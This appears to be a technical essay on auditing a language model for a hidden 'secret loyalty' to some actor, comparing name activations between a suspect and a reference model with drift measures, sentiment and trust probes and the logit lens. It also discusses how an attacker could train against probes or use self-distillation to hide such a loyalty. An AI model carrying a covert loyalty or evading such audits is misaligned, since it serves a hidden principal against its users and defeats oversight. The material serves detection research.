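The auditor can reduce the risk by fitting the map only on names she has no reason to suspect. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), a study of how Sinhala words changed over the centuries, similarly uses 210 words with a consistent form as anchors. Several thousand anchors would be better for an audit because the representations have so many coordinates. If the suspect model was fine-tuned from the reference model, she shouldn't fit a map.

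She can also avoid the question of coordinates by comparing distances within each model. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, listed the distances between all pairs of entities in a table $D$, before and after a change to the model, and computed

$$R=\frac{\|D_{\text{after}}-D_{\text{before}}\|_F}{\|D_{\text{before}}\|_F}.$$

Rotating all the vectors together, or shifting them all by the same amount, leaves $R$ unchanged. An auditor could apply the formula to one row of the table at a time to get one number per name. But a politician's row also changes when the vectors for party colleagues have moved and the politician's own vector has not.

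### Removing what all names share

Much of what later training changes is similar from name to name. If the training taught a chat format, for example, the activation at any name may change a little because the model now expects a conversation. The auditor estimates this *common shift* $c$ by taking the median of each coordinate over all the entity shifts. An average would also do, but a few extreme names can distort it. Subtracting the common shift gives the *adjusted shift*:

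$$a(e)=d(e)-c .$$

Suppose the common shift in the invented example is $(0.2, 0.1, 0.1)$. The table compares the company with an ordinary entity from the same list.

| Invented entity | Entity shift | Raw length | Adjusted shift | Adjusted length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | (0.2, 0.1, 1.0) | 1.02 | (0, 0, 0.9) | 0.9 |
| An ordinary entity | (0.2, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.46 | (0, 0, 0.3) | 0.3 |

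The company's shift is about 2.2 times as long as the ordinary entity's before the adjustment and three times as long after it. The adjustment increases this ratio more when the common shift is large compared with the differences between names, which is likely after extensive training.

Researchers who study fine-tuning use similar steps. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures a model's drift as the distance between its average activations before and after training, which is the length of the common shift when computed with averages. Chopra subtracts the average change before looking for patterns in the rest. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that narrow fine-tuning leaves a nearly constant bias even on unrelated text, so the auditor should keep the common shift.

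One common shift for the whole list may be too crude. *Diagnosing Representation Dynamics in NER Model Extension* (2025) reports how far names drifted on average when researchers retrained a model that labels names in text. The mean drift was 3.0 for people, 2.8 for places and 1.3 for organisations, which was about the same as for words that are not names. If large language models behave similarly, an auditor who pools all names could find that politicians look unusual next to companies only because they are people. She can compute a separate common shift for each type of actor if each type has enough names for a stable median.

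### Allowing for the ways in which names usually move

Even after this adjustment, ordinary names move more in some directions than in others. In Chopra's early layer, a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variation left after he subtracted the average change, depending on the task. In the late layer, the largest share for any one direction was between 17% and 33%. He pooled all tokens, so part of this may come from the huge values at first tokens and punctuation rather than from words like names. Still, a long shift in a direction where many names move is less surprising than a shorter shift in a direction where almost none do.

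The *Mahalanobis distance* takes this into account:

$$D(e)=\sqrt{a(e)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}a(e)} .$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the adjusted shifts, which describes how much they vary in each coordinate and which coordinates vary together. When the coordinates vary independently, the formula divides each one by its standard deviation before computing the length. Suppose the standard deviations in the invented example are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The company has a distance of $0.9/0.3=3$, and the ordinary entity has a distance of 1. A third entity with the adjusted shift $(0.4, 0, 0)$ has a distance of 4. Its shift is less than half as long as the company's, but its distance is larger because shifts vary less in that direction.

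The main difficulty is estimating $\Sigma$. With 4,000 coordinates it has about 8 million distinct entries, and 5,000 names are too few to estimate them well. With fewer names than coordinates, the estimated matrix has no inverse. Statisticians usually use *shrinkage*, which replaces $\Sigma$ with a mixture such as $(1-\lambda)\Sigma+\lambda\tau I$, where $\tau$ is the average variance, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. A larger $\lambda$ makes the result more stable and closer to the plain length.

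In *Zero-Direction Probing*, Pandey (2025) proposes an extreme version of a related idea, which is to look only at directions in which the reference model's activations do not vary at all, so that any later variation must be a change. The proposal is purely mathematical and has not been tested in experiments. In practice, many directions that show no variation in a limited sample may vary on inputs the sample did not cover.

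The Mahalanobis distance can also miss a loyalty. If ordinary training makes the model somewhat warmer towards some actors and cooler towards others, the names' shifts will vary a lot along the direction that represents warmth, and the distance will give little weight to a principal's shift along that direction. The adjusted length works better in that case, so the auditor should compute both.

### Harmless training moves some names more than others

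All of these measures would be easier to interpret if ordinary training moved every innocent name by about the same amount. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, provide some of the best evidence that it does not. They wanted to know why teaching a model new facts makes it forget old ones. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B 10,000 invented facts, each of which placed a made-up location in a real country. They also tracked *held-out* entities, real places that the model already knew well and that did not appear in this training. For each one, they read the activation at the last token of the name after layer 14 of 28, and averaged the cosine distance from its value before training:

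$$\mathrm{RD}_t=\underset{x}{\text{average}}\left[\,1-\cos\big(h_0(x),h_t(x)\big)\right],$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the activation for place $x$ after $t$ training steps.

When the made-up locations had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), the held-out places drifted by about 11%, an angle of roughly 27 degrees. When the locations had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", the drift levelled off at about 5%. It also stayed near 5% with realistic names when Kaplan and colleagues used *self-distillation*, which penalises the model when its predicted probabilities depart from those of an earlier snapshot. In all three cases the drift reached about 5% during the first pass through the training data. Kaplan and colleagues attribute this initial drift to learning the question format, and the remaining six points in the first case to interference between similar names.

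To test this explanation, they varied how much the made-up names resembled real ones. They measured the similarity in the original model and, after training, counted how many known facts the model got wrong.

| Made-up names | Similarity to real cities before training | Drop in accuracy on known facts, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Pieces of real names, two of them replaced by random ones | 0.58 | 3.8 |
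| Pieces of real names, one of them replaced by a random one | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Pieces of real names only | 0.71 | 10.3 |

When the number of facts rose from 10,000 to a million, the model's score fell 39 points with realistic names and at most 4 with random identifiers. It made almost no difference whether the answers were real countries, made-up countries or random labels, so the drop depended on the kind of name being taught.

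Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of memory. Each name has a vector $k$, and the network stores a fact by linking that vector to an answer. Learning a new fact about name $j$ then changes the score of an answer $y$ for an old name $h$ by

$$\delta_y = g_y\,(k_j\cdot k_h),$$

where $g_y$ depends on the learning rate and the answers but not on the old name. The dot product measures how similar the two names' vectors are, so training on one name disturbs similar names most. The derivation treats the vectors as fixed, however, so it explains why the model forgets facts, not why the vectors themselves move. The graded experiment in the table also measured forgetting rather than drift. That names move further the more they resemble the training material is therefore a plausible inference, supported directly only by the comparison between 11% and 5%.

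Kaplan and colleagues also measured how much the cosine similarities between pairs of held-out places changed. The average change was about 0.07 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.02 with self-distillation, so the places had moved relative to one another, and subtracting a common shift would not remove this movement. The places had also moved away from the new, made-up locations, as their similarity to those locations fell by about 0.09. An auditor who expects a principal's rivals or colleagues to shift in the same direction as the principal could therefore miss them.

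Nishi and colleagues found a similar spread when they edited single facts. They trained a small model on 2,048 artificial entities arranged in circles, then edited the model to give an entity a different neighbour. The distances between all the entities changed, including those that reflected relations the edit had not touched. The distortion was about fifteen times greater when the new neighbour was four steps away from the old one than when it was one step away. They saw the same kind of distortion in Llama 3 8B after editing the order of the months. These edits contradict what the model had learned and change the weights more abruptly than fine-tuning does, so ordinary training probably causes less distortion.

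How far a name's representation moves also depends on the name's history in the original training. *DeformAr* (2025) compares the representations of individual tokens before and after fine-tuning, and attributes the differences in how far they moved to several factors, including how often and in what contexts a token appeared in the original training. It infers these factors from the model's behaviour because the original training data was not available.

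Kaplan and colleagues studied only places and report averages, but an auditor also needs to know how widely individual names vary around those averages. Even so, their results are enough to show that a large shift does not by itself indicate a loyalty. If a company fine-tunes its model on recent news about Italian regional politics, Italian politicians may move further than Japanese ones without anyone having favoured them. To check for this, the auditor can find, say, the 50 names whose vectors are closest to a given name's in the reference model, and subtract their median shift from that name's shift instead of subtracting the common shift. News coverage of a country does not as easily explain why one minister has moved much further than the country's other ministers. But if a loyalty to the minister has also moved his colleagues, this comparison subtracts part of the evidence, so the auditor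 needs the result with the common shift as well.

Self-distillation kept unrelated names closer to their original positions than ordinary fine-tuning did, and the model still learned the new facts almost as well. If a developer trains this way, a principal might be easier to notice because the other names shift less. But an attacker could also use self-distillation, and nobody seems to have tested whether it would reduce the principal's shift as much as those of unrelated names.

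## Whether the model's sentiment or trust toward the entity has changed

A mayor's vector could move equally far whether the suspect model has learned where she went to school or has come to favour her, so distance alone cannot distinguish these cases. The auditor learns more by measuring the shift along directions whose meaning the auditor has already established, such as the direction from unfavourable to favourable.

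### Knowledge, evaluation, trust and loyalty

A model's knowledge of an actor consists of the facts it can state or use, such as offices held or products sold. Its evaluation is how favourably it represents the actor, which usually shows in the tone of its descriptions. Trust means that the model accepts a claim more readily because this actor made it. A loyal model acts for the actor's benefit. These often go together, but each pair can come apart:

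| Present | Absent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Favourable evaluation | The model recounts a dictator's career in detail and describes him as a tyrant |
| Knowledge | Trust | It knows a convicted fraudster's whole history and discounts what he says |
| Knowledge | Loyalty | It has learned years of news about a mayor and helps her opponents just as much |
| Favourable evaluation | Trust | It describes a comedian warmly but does not accept his medical advice |
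| Trust | Loyalty | It relies on a statistics office's figures but would not hide the office's mistakes |
| Loyalty | Favourable evaluation | It describes an arms dealer in neutral terms and steers contracts to him |

The arms dealer is the hardest case for a sentiment measurement, because the model's evaluation may hardly change if an attacker trains only the actions and keeps the descriptions neutral. The opposite case, where the evaluation changes but the model doesn't plan how to serve the entity, is probably more common. A commenter on *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that subtly favouring an entity is quite different from reasoning strategically about how to serve it, and a warmer evaluation could be enough to produce the favouring. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions look more like trust than favouritism or strategic service, since the answers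 they influenced need not have benefited him.

Researchers can read a model's sentiment from its activations fairly well, but they can read its trust less well. There is no established direction for loyalty in general, so the auditor has to use sentiment and trust as indirect evidence of it.

### Building a sentiment probe

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) wrote the standard work on sentiment directions, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They filled a template for short film reviews with either positive or negative adjectives and verbs, and recorded the activations at the adjectives. They then computed a direction from negative to positive in five ways, the simplest of which subtracts the average negative activation from the average positive one. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, the five directions had pairwise cosine similarities between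 0.73 and 0.99, compared with at most 0.02 with a random direction. The directions from the simplest method and from logistic regression were almost identical.

The model also uses this direction. Tigges and colleagues took real film reviews that a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had classified correctly and removed the sentiment direction from the model's activations at every token and layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Removing random directions changed it by less than one percentage point.

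They found that when the Pythia model was given a story in which John hates parties and is later invited to one, it copied information about his preference to the later mention of "John" and to the commas in between. So sentiment does collect at names, where the auditor takes her readings. But this sentiment came from the preceding text, so a gloomy opening could make any name later in the sentence look disliked.

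To adapt the method to names, the auditor first writes pairs of sentences that differ in sentiment and as little else as possible. The sentiment has to come before the name so that the activation at the name can reflect it. "After the rescue, the crowd cheered for Acme" and "After the fraud, the crowd jeered at Acme" are one such pair, although a rescue and a fraud also differ in topic. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, show how to control for topic more strictly. They generated 221 everyday events, each with a good and a bad outcome. In one, a restaurant changes a reservation time and tells its guests either clearly or badly. They wrote each version in four tones and for four audiences, which gave 3,536 texts.

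The auditor then runs her sentences through the reference model and records the activation at each name. If $\bar h_+$ and $\bar h_-$ are the averages over the positive and negative sentences, the *valence direction* is

$$u=\frac{\bar h_+-\bar h_-}{\|\bar h_+-\bar h_-\|}.$$

The *valence score* of any other activation $h$ is its dot product with $u$.

She has to leave some entities, with all their aliases, out of the fit and test the score on them. Otherwise the direction could encode that Acme happened to appear in more of the positive sentences. Du and colleagues split their data by event for the same reason. A harder test leaves out a whole category. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a model's choices between pairs of tasks to predict which tasks it prefers. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, the correlation between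 predicted and actual preferences was 0.87 on new tasks and 0.83 on tasks from a topic absent from the training data. For a larger Qwen model, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.87. The auditor could similarly fit her direction on companies and politicians and test it on charities.

Next she needs to check that the probe isn't just detecting something simpler, such as vocabulary. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared probes for harmful requests with classifiers that used only the text. On a test set where harmless requests also contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", the probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text classifier reached 0.73. On prompts from another source, the probes reached only 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. So a probe's advantage over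 word counting can nearly disappear when the test set changes.

Gilg and colleagues used a stronger comparison. They compared their probe on Gemma with a probe trained on the output of a separate model that encodes the content of a text. Both probes normally scored harmless responses above harmful ones. When Gemma was prompted to play an evil character, the probe on Gemma reversed this order, but the probe on the text encoder did not. The direction in Gemma evidently reflected more than the topic of the conversation.

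Fame needs a separate check. Well-known charities and well-known criminals both appear often in training text, but the list of admired names may be more famous overall than the list of despised ones. The auditor can match the two groups on Wikipedia page views and name length. She can also compute a direction from obscure to famous names in the same way as $u$. If this direction has a high cosine similarity with $u$, a politician who has only become more famous would also appear better liked.

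A probe that passes these tests has still learned from sentences that express the sentiment, whereas a hidden loyalty would be stored in the model's weights. The auditor should therefore put held-out names into neutral sentences and check whether the probe's valence scores for them agree with how favourably the reference model describes the same actors when asked. Buyl and colleagues rated such descriptions, and their method can be used to collect this evidence for thousands of people.

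The closest evidence that a fixed direction registers a new attitude comes from Gilg and colleagues, who added instructions such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt and measured both the probe's scores and the model's choices. On tasks about the subject of the instruction, changes in score correlated with changes in choice at about 0.95. However, an attitude learned in training may look different inside the model from one set by a prompt.

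One direction also misses much of the difference between positive and negative text. When Du and colleagues averaged over many events, the differences pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.98. For individual pairs, that direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Part of the rest varied systematically with tone and audience. A valence score is therefore more reliable as an average over many sentences, and an unchanged score is weak evidence that the model's attitude has not changed.

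### Measuring trust

Probes for trust are less accurate. In *Do You Trust Me?* (2026), the best probes for trustworthiness read the outputs of single attention heads and were 62% to 67% accurate in three models. LoRA fine-tuning improved the probes at some layers but did not change where in the model the signal was strongest.

It is also unclear what such probes measure. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested probes for the credibility of sources in two 32-billion-parameter models. A probe for a source's methodology transferred to new subject areas with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.92. A probe for whether the source's numbers were valid stayed near chance, at 0.52 and 0.56, although the models represented whether numbers were present. When the prompt combined several sources, the differences between credible and doubtful ones could no longer be detected. A probe like this might show an auditor that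 the suspect model associates an actor with the outward signs of credibility, but not that it believes the actor.

A more direct approach is to attribute the same claim to different actors, as in "According to Acme, the bridge will reopen in May", and measure whether the model represents the claim as true. The auditor would take this reading at the end of the claim. Researchers have built probes for truth from sets of true and false statements. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes fitting such probes on an unmodified model and applying them unchanged to fine-tuned versions, keeping only the layers where the probe's AUROC on its training data was at least 0.95. If $t_M(e)$ is the truth score in model $M$ when actor $e$ makes the claim, and $\bar t_M$ is the average over all actors, the change in trust is

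$$\big[t_S(e)-\bar t_S\big]-\big[t_R(e)-\bar t_R\big].$$

The claims have to be ones that neither model can check from memory. This test is only a suggestion, but it would measure whether a model accepts an actor's statements, which a direction fitted to "reliable" and "unreliable" would not.

Trust and evaluation may be hard to separate in practice. Gilg and colleagues' preference probe also distinguished true statements from false ones, although they had trained it only on choices between tasks. The average scores for true and false statements differed by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. If a name has moved along the valence direction, an auditor should therefore check how similar that direction is to the truth direction before deciding whether the model's evaluation of the entity or its trust in it has changed.

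### Applying one probe to both models

Once the auditor has a valence direction, she applies it to the entity vectors from both models. If the probe adds a constant $b$ to the dot product, the change in a name's score is

$$\big(u\cdot v_S(e)+b\big)-\big(u\cdot v_R(e)+b\big)=u\cdot d(e).$$

The constant cancels, leaving the projection of the entity shift onto the valence direction. Subtracting the common shift first gives $u\cdot a(e)$.

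Suppose the valence direction in the earlier example is $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. The invented company's adjusted shift was $(0,0,0.9)$, so its valence changed by $0.8\times0.9=0.72$. The ordinary entity's adjusted shift was $(0,0,0.3)$, so its valence changed by 0.24. A third entity, with an adjusted shift of $(0.4,0,0)$, had the largest Mahalanobis distance of the three, but its valence change is zero, so this probe does not measure any change in praise or blame toward it.

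The auditor should express each shift as a fraction of the average distance between the positive and negative training sentences along $u$. If that distance is 2.4, the company has moved 30% of it and the ordinary entity 10%. The auditor should not call the company "liked" just because its score is now above the probe's threshold. Tsatsos found that a threshold that caught 90% of harmful requests in one test set caught only 19% to 34% in another. Comparing names in the same sentences avoids this problem.

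It also helps to know how much of a shift lies along the valence direction. For the company, this is 0.72 of a shift of length 0.9, a cosine similarity of 0.8. A value that high is plausible only because the example has three coordinates. In a space of 4,000 coordinates, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{4000}$, or 0.016, so even 0.1 could be notable. But real shifts are not spread evenly over all directions, so a better comparison uses several control directions that the auditor fits in the same way to properties unrelated to sentiment, such as formality or sentence length.

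### Whether the reference's probe still works in the suspect

All of this assumes that $u$ still means the same thing in the suspect model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) describes a case in which a fixed probe failed completely. The researchers trained a probe to tell harmful from harmless responses, then fine-tuned two models to lower the probe's score. The probe stopped flagging harmful responses, but the models still produced them. The activations for harmful and harmless responses had shifted in the same direction across the probe's boundary, and were still as easy to tell apart as before. New probes trained on the fine-tuned models reached AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models.

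If every activation moves by the same vector $t$ and nothing else changes, the auditor's method is unaffected. Each entity shift then contains $t$, so the common shift equals $t$ and subtracting it removes the movement exactly. If the principal's activation in the suspect model also moved by a further amount, that amount remains after the subtraction.

A rotation is harder to correct because it moves each name by an amount that depends on where the name was. Suppose the activations turn by an angle $\theta$ around their average, in the plane of $u$ and some direction $w$ at right angles to it. If a name's coordinates along these directions were $x$ and $y$, measured from the average, its valence score according to the old probe changes by

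$$(\cos\theta-1)\,x-(\sin\theta)\,y .$$

For a rotation of 30 degrees this is about $-0.13x-0.5y$. Let $w$ be a direction that separates companies, at $y=2$, from people, at $y=-2$, and let all of them have neutral valence, so $x=0$. After the rotation, every company appears to have lost 1 point of valence and every person to have gained 1, although the model's attitude to them has not changed. If the list contains equally many of each, the common shift is about zero, so subtracting it changes almost nothing. These false changes of 1 point are larger than the company's 0.72 in the example above.

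Using separate common shifts for companies and people would fix this case, but $w$ could also separate regions or professions. Comparing a name with its nearest neighbours in the reference model is more general, because neighbours have similar coordinates and a rotation moves them by similar amounts.

Tsatsos measured how far directions rotated between four base models and their successors. Each base model had two successors, the developer's chat model and a model that had learned to reason by imitating about 800,000 training examples curated with the larger DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to harmful prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees. In the reasoning models, directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", turned by similar amounts. Yet the base model's probe worked about as well in the successors, with changes in AUROC between −0.01 and +0.03 on the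 main test set. Under simple assumptions, a probe at an angle $\theta$ to the ideal one keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the classes. That share would have been 82% to 86% in the reasoning models, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation went into directions that the probe does not read.

This is encouraging, but an AUROC can hide errors that matter to the auditor. It measures how often harmful prompts score higher than safe ones within one model, while she needs the change in one name's score between two models. A false change of half a point could mislead her about that name even if it hardly affected the ranking of two large classes. She should therefore fit a second valence direction on the suspect model, using the same sentences and leaving out the names she wants to test, and be cautious about any name that stands out with only one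 of the two directions.

Where the probe is applied also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined probes for information about a text's authorship in models before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Probes applied at positions within the text transferred between the two versions with little loss, at most 0.15 standard deviations of class separation when averaged across models. At the position where the model forms its answer, even probes trained on the post-trained model often did worse than their base-model counterparts, by 0.38 to 0.90 standard deviations in four of six model families. Names occur within the text, which is another reason to probe there.

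Some training breaks probes. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps of training. An *affine map* (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) restored them in all nine cases. Fitting it required no labels, only both versions' activations on the same inputs. An auditor whose probe fails its test on the suspect could fit such a map on ordinary text, at the risk of also hiding part of a real change. The map is probably unnecessary for a model trained only briefly or only by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Tsatsos examined had activations almost identical to the base model's.

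Unlike the models in the September paper, an ordinary suspect model has not been trained to deceive the auditor's probe. But an attacker who expects a sentiment test could add a similar penalty that keeps the principal's valence score unchanged. Subtracting the common shift would not undo this, because the penalty would affect only one name. The auditor should keep her contrast sentences secret, and she can fit a fresh probe, which recovered the property in that paper. Neither step guarantees success against an attacker who trains against many probes at once.

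### What harmless training does to such measurements

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used the same arithmetic to monitor whole models. They studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects. They fitted directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and sycophancy, by contrasting prompts that told the original model to show or lack each trait. During fine-tuning, they averaged the model's activations over 115 neutral prompts and projected the change in that average onto each direction.

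They used the seven projections to predict how often a model would give misaligned answers, and flagged a checkpoint if the predicted rate exceeded 6%. They tested this on 468 checkpoints from datasets they had not used to fit the predictor, and missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. They also tested a *persona vector*, a single direction representing a character trait, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues had proposed in 2025 for monitoring personality changes during fine-tuning. With a vector for "evil", they missed 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 25.5% of safe ones.

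A control experiment shows why one direction produces so many false alarms. Nghiem and colleagues trained each of four models once on reckless answers to questions about extreme sports and once on sensible answers to the same questions. Training on the sensible answers caused almost no misalignment, at most 0.5% of responses. But in the space of seven traits, it moved LLaMA 72% as far as training on the reckless answers did, and Qwen 65% as far. The pattern across the traits was different, and the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high for LLaMA and 39% as high for Qwen.

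An auditor should expect the same of names, since harmless training on a company's press releases could move the company's name a long way along the valence direction. She could fit further directions for fame, trust, formality and power, and check whether the overall pattern looks like the effect of news coverage or of favouritism. But Nghiem and colleagues learned which patterns were dangerous from labelled examples. When they removed all the harmful-advice datasets and the extreme-sports data from those examples, the share of dangerous checkpoints they missed rose to 68%. The auditor has no labelled examples of loyalty in the suspect model. She could make some by implanting loyalties to various invented principals in copies of the reference model, but she would be assuming that the real attacker's training leaves a similar pattern.

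The method also depended on the starting model, since a predictor calibrated on models that were clean before fine-tuning failed on models that were already misaligned. Nghiem and colleagues did not test hidden backdoors, and their averages cover the whole model, so their results don't show that the projections would single out one name.

### Telling two models apart and naming the principal

2vane built LoyalLens, the unreviewed project mentioned earlier, for a hackathon on secret loyalties. Apart Research held the hackathon on 24–26 July 2026, according to *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, a participant's account. The loyal model and its neutral control were trained on identical data except for about 120 tokens of the answers, which favour a fictional principal in one version and nobody in the other. Both models saw the principal's name equally often and learned the same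 background about it so, unlike in a real audit, a difference between them cannot come from what they know about the principal.

2vane responds to the objection that the perfect AUROC only shows that any two fine-tuned models can be told apart by saying that the loyalty is the only difference here. That is true of the training text, but two copies trained on the same text can still end up with slightly different weights if the order of the examples or the random starting values differ, and a probe might detect that. Comparing two neutral controls from separate training runs would show how much of the result this explains.

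Even if the loyalty causes the whole difference between the two models, that difference does not identify the principal. A probe can tell the models apart by any consistent difference in their activations, including a shift common to all names. In the invented example, every name moved by about $(0.2,0.1,0.1)$, so an auditor with labelled activations from both models could learn to recognise the suspect model from almost any name. But this common shift is the same for the principal and for a bakery. LoyalLens succeeds on prompts that never mention the principal, which suggests that its probe relies at least partly on a general change of this kind.

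Naming the principal also requires more information than identifying which model produced an activation, because there are 5,000 possible principals and only two models. Training a probe on model organisms with known principals does not solve this problem, because 2vane's directions did not transfer between principals. There might still be similarities among principals of the same kind. In *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, xero91 published ten small loyal models from the same hackathon, covering five categories of principal, to test whether a probe generalises across categories.

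LoyalLens is more useful for the distinction between liking and loyalty. 2vane gave the models decisions with two options, one of which favours the principal, and measured how much more probable the model made that option, on a logarithmic scale. The project fits this margin $y$ with

$$y=\alpha+\beta m+\gamma c .$$

The intercept $\alpha$ is how much the model favours the principal regardless of the stakes. The slope $\beta$ is how strongly that preference grows with the principal's stake in the decision, which $m$ apparently measures. The project's README does not define the remaining variable, $c$.

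Suppose a model must choose between two suppliers, one of which is its principal. If it prefers the principal by a margin of 2 whether the contract is worth a thousand euros or a million, $\alpha$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 0. If the margin rises from 0.5 to 3 as the contract's value increases, $\beta$ is positive, and the model treats the principal's gain as a reason to act. 2vane compares the estimates for the loyal model with those for the control. It reports that the training changed $\alpha$ but not $\beta$, both in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights and in SmolLM2, a model of similar size from another family.

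By this measure, the models favoured their principal without working out what would benefit it most. Models this small may not be able to do that, and 120 changed tokens may be too few to teach them. The result is fairly encouraging for sentiment probes, which have the best chance of detecting a loyalty that consists mainly of a warmer evaluation. A model that strategically pursues its principal's interests would be more dangerous, and might not evaluate the principal any more warmly than the reference model does.

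## Which words the changed representation points to

A valence direction can only measure changes the auditor thought of in advance. If the suspect model has come to represent a company as a safe investment, or a politician as the rightful president, a probe for general favourability may detect part of the change but cannot show what it is. The auditor can instead convert the activations into words and look at which words score higher in the suspect model than in the other version.

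### From an activation to a list of words

A language model ends every computation by turning a vector into scores for words. After the final layer it *normalises* the activation, which means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies the result by an output matrix that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token $t$ a score $z_t$, called its *logit*. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

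$$p_t=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}} .$$

The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this last step to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did not exist. For an activation $h$, the logit of token $t$ is

$$z_t(h)=r_t\cdot\mathrm{norm}(h),$$

where $r_t$ is the token's row in the output matrix. The auditor sorts the tokens by logit and reads the top of the list. Geva and colleagues used this kind of reading to find what a model associates with a name.

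To compare two models, she reads the same name in both and subtracts:

$$\Delta_t(e)=z_t\big(v_S(e)\big)-z_t\big(v_R(e)\big).$$

Suppose the logit of "trusted" after the name of an invented company, Acme, is 2.0 in the reference and 3.1 in the suspect. That is a rise of 1.1, compared with 0.2 for the average name, so Acme's excess is 0.9. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, because the sum in the softmax cancels. The excess therefore multiplies the odds of "trusted" against a token with no excess by $e^{0.9}$, or about 2.5. Adding 0.9 to every token's logit would not change any of the probabilities, so the auditor should first subtract each model's average logit over the whole vocabulary from its logits.

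"Trusted" may still be a very unlikely next word. After "Later that day they discussed Acme", the most likely next token in both models is probably "and" or a full stop. The auditor uses the logits as a clue to what the model associates with Acme, not as a prediction of what it will write.

She should also use one output matrix for both models, normally the reference model's. LoRA usually leaves this matrix unchanged, but full fine-tuning changes it, and a change to the row for "trusted" could be mistaken for a change in how the model represents Acme.

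### Subtracting the readings or decoding the shift

The auditor could also apply the lens directly to the entity shift. This gives a different answer from subtracting the two readings, because the lens involves normalisation as well as a matrix multiplication.

In the earlier example with three coordinates, the reference represents a company as $(3,4,0)$ and the suspect as $(3.2,4.1,1.0)$. Many models normalise a vector by dividing it by the root mean square of its coordinates. If the auditor normalises both vectors and then subtracts, she gets about $(0.01,-0.04,0.33)$. If she normalises the shift $(0.2,0.1,1.0)$ itself, she gets about $(0.34,0.17,1.69)$. The second coordinate has opposite signs in the two results because it grew from 4 to 4.1 while the vector grew by a larger proportion, so the coordinate's share of the vector fell. If a token's logit depends mainly on that coordinate,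 the logit would appear to fall under the first method and rise under the second.

Decoding the shift also discards its size. A shift in the same direction but a hundred times smaller would produce the same list of words, so a name that has barely moved can have a list that looks as meaningful as the principal's. The list is therefore useful for describing a shift the auditor already knows to be large, but not for ranking names.

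A compromise is to divide both models' vectors by the size of the reference's vector. The change in each logit is then proportional to $r_t\cdot d(e)$ and still reflects how far the name's representation has moved.

### One number for each name

With 5,000 names and a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000 tokens, the auditor has 750 million differences to reduce to one number per name. One option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities at the name. It covers the whole vocabulary, so she does not have to guess which words matter.

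However, the divergence gives most weight to words that are already likely. Suppose "trusted" has a probability of 0.1% in the reference and its odds rise by a factor of 2.5. If the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, this adds about 0.0006 nats. If "and" goes from 30% to 35%, the divergence is about 0.0056 nats, roughly ten times as much, even though this change probably has nothing to do with the company. The divergence also doesn't show whether the words that gained are flattering or hostile.

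The other option is a fixed list of words, half favourable and half unfavourable. For each word, the auditor takes the change in its logit and subtracts the change for the average name. She then averages these excesses over the favourable words and subtracts their average over the unfavourable ones. If "trusted" and "honest" have excesses of 0.9 and 0.5, and "corrupt" and "dangerous" have excesses of −0.4 and −0.2, the score is $0.7-(-0.3)=1.0$. If she uses a common scale for both models, the score is the projection of the shift onto a fixed direction, so the list works like a valence probe that needs no training sentences.

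A score based on a word list can miss changes in words outside the list. If the suspect model now associates a politician with "destiny" and "throne", a score based on ordinary words of praise may barely change. Favourable and unfavourable words can also cancel out. A model trained on heated arguments about a minister may associate her more strongly with both "heroic" and "corrupt", leaving her score near zero. Adding up the absolute changes avoids this cancellation, but it also adds up the noise from every word. The auditor can use a score to rank the names, then read the associated words for those near the top.

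### Early layers and broken words

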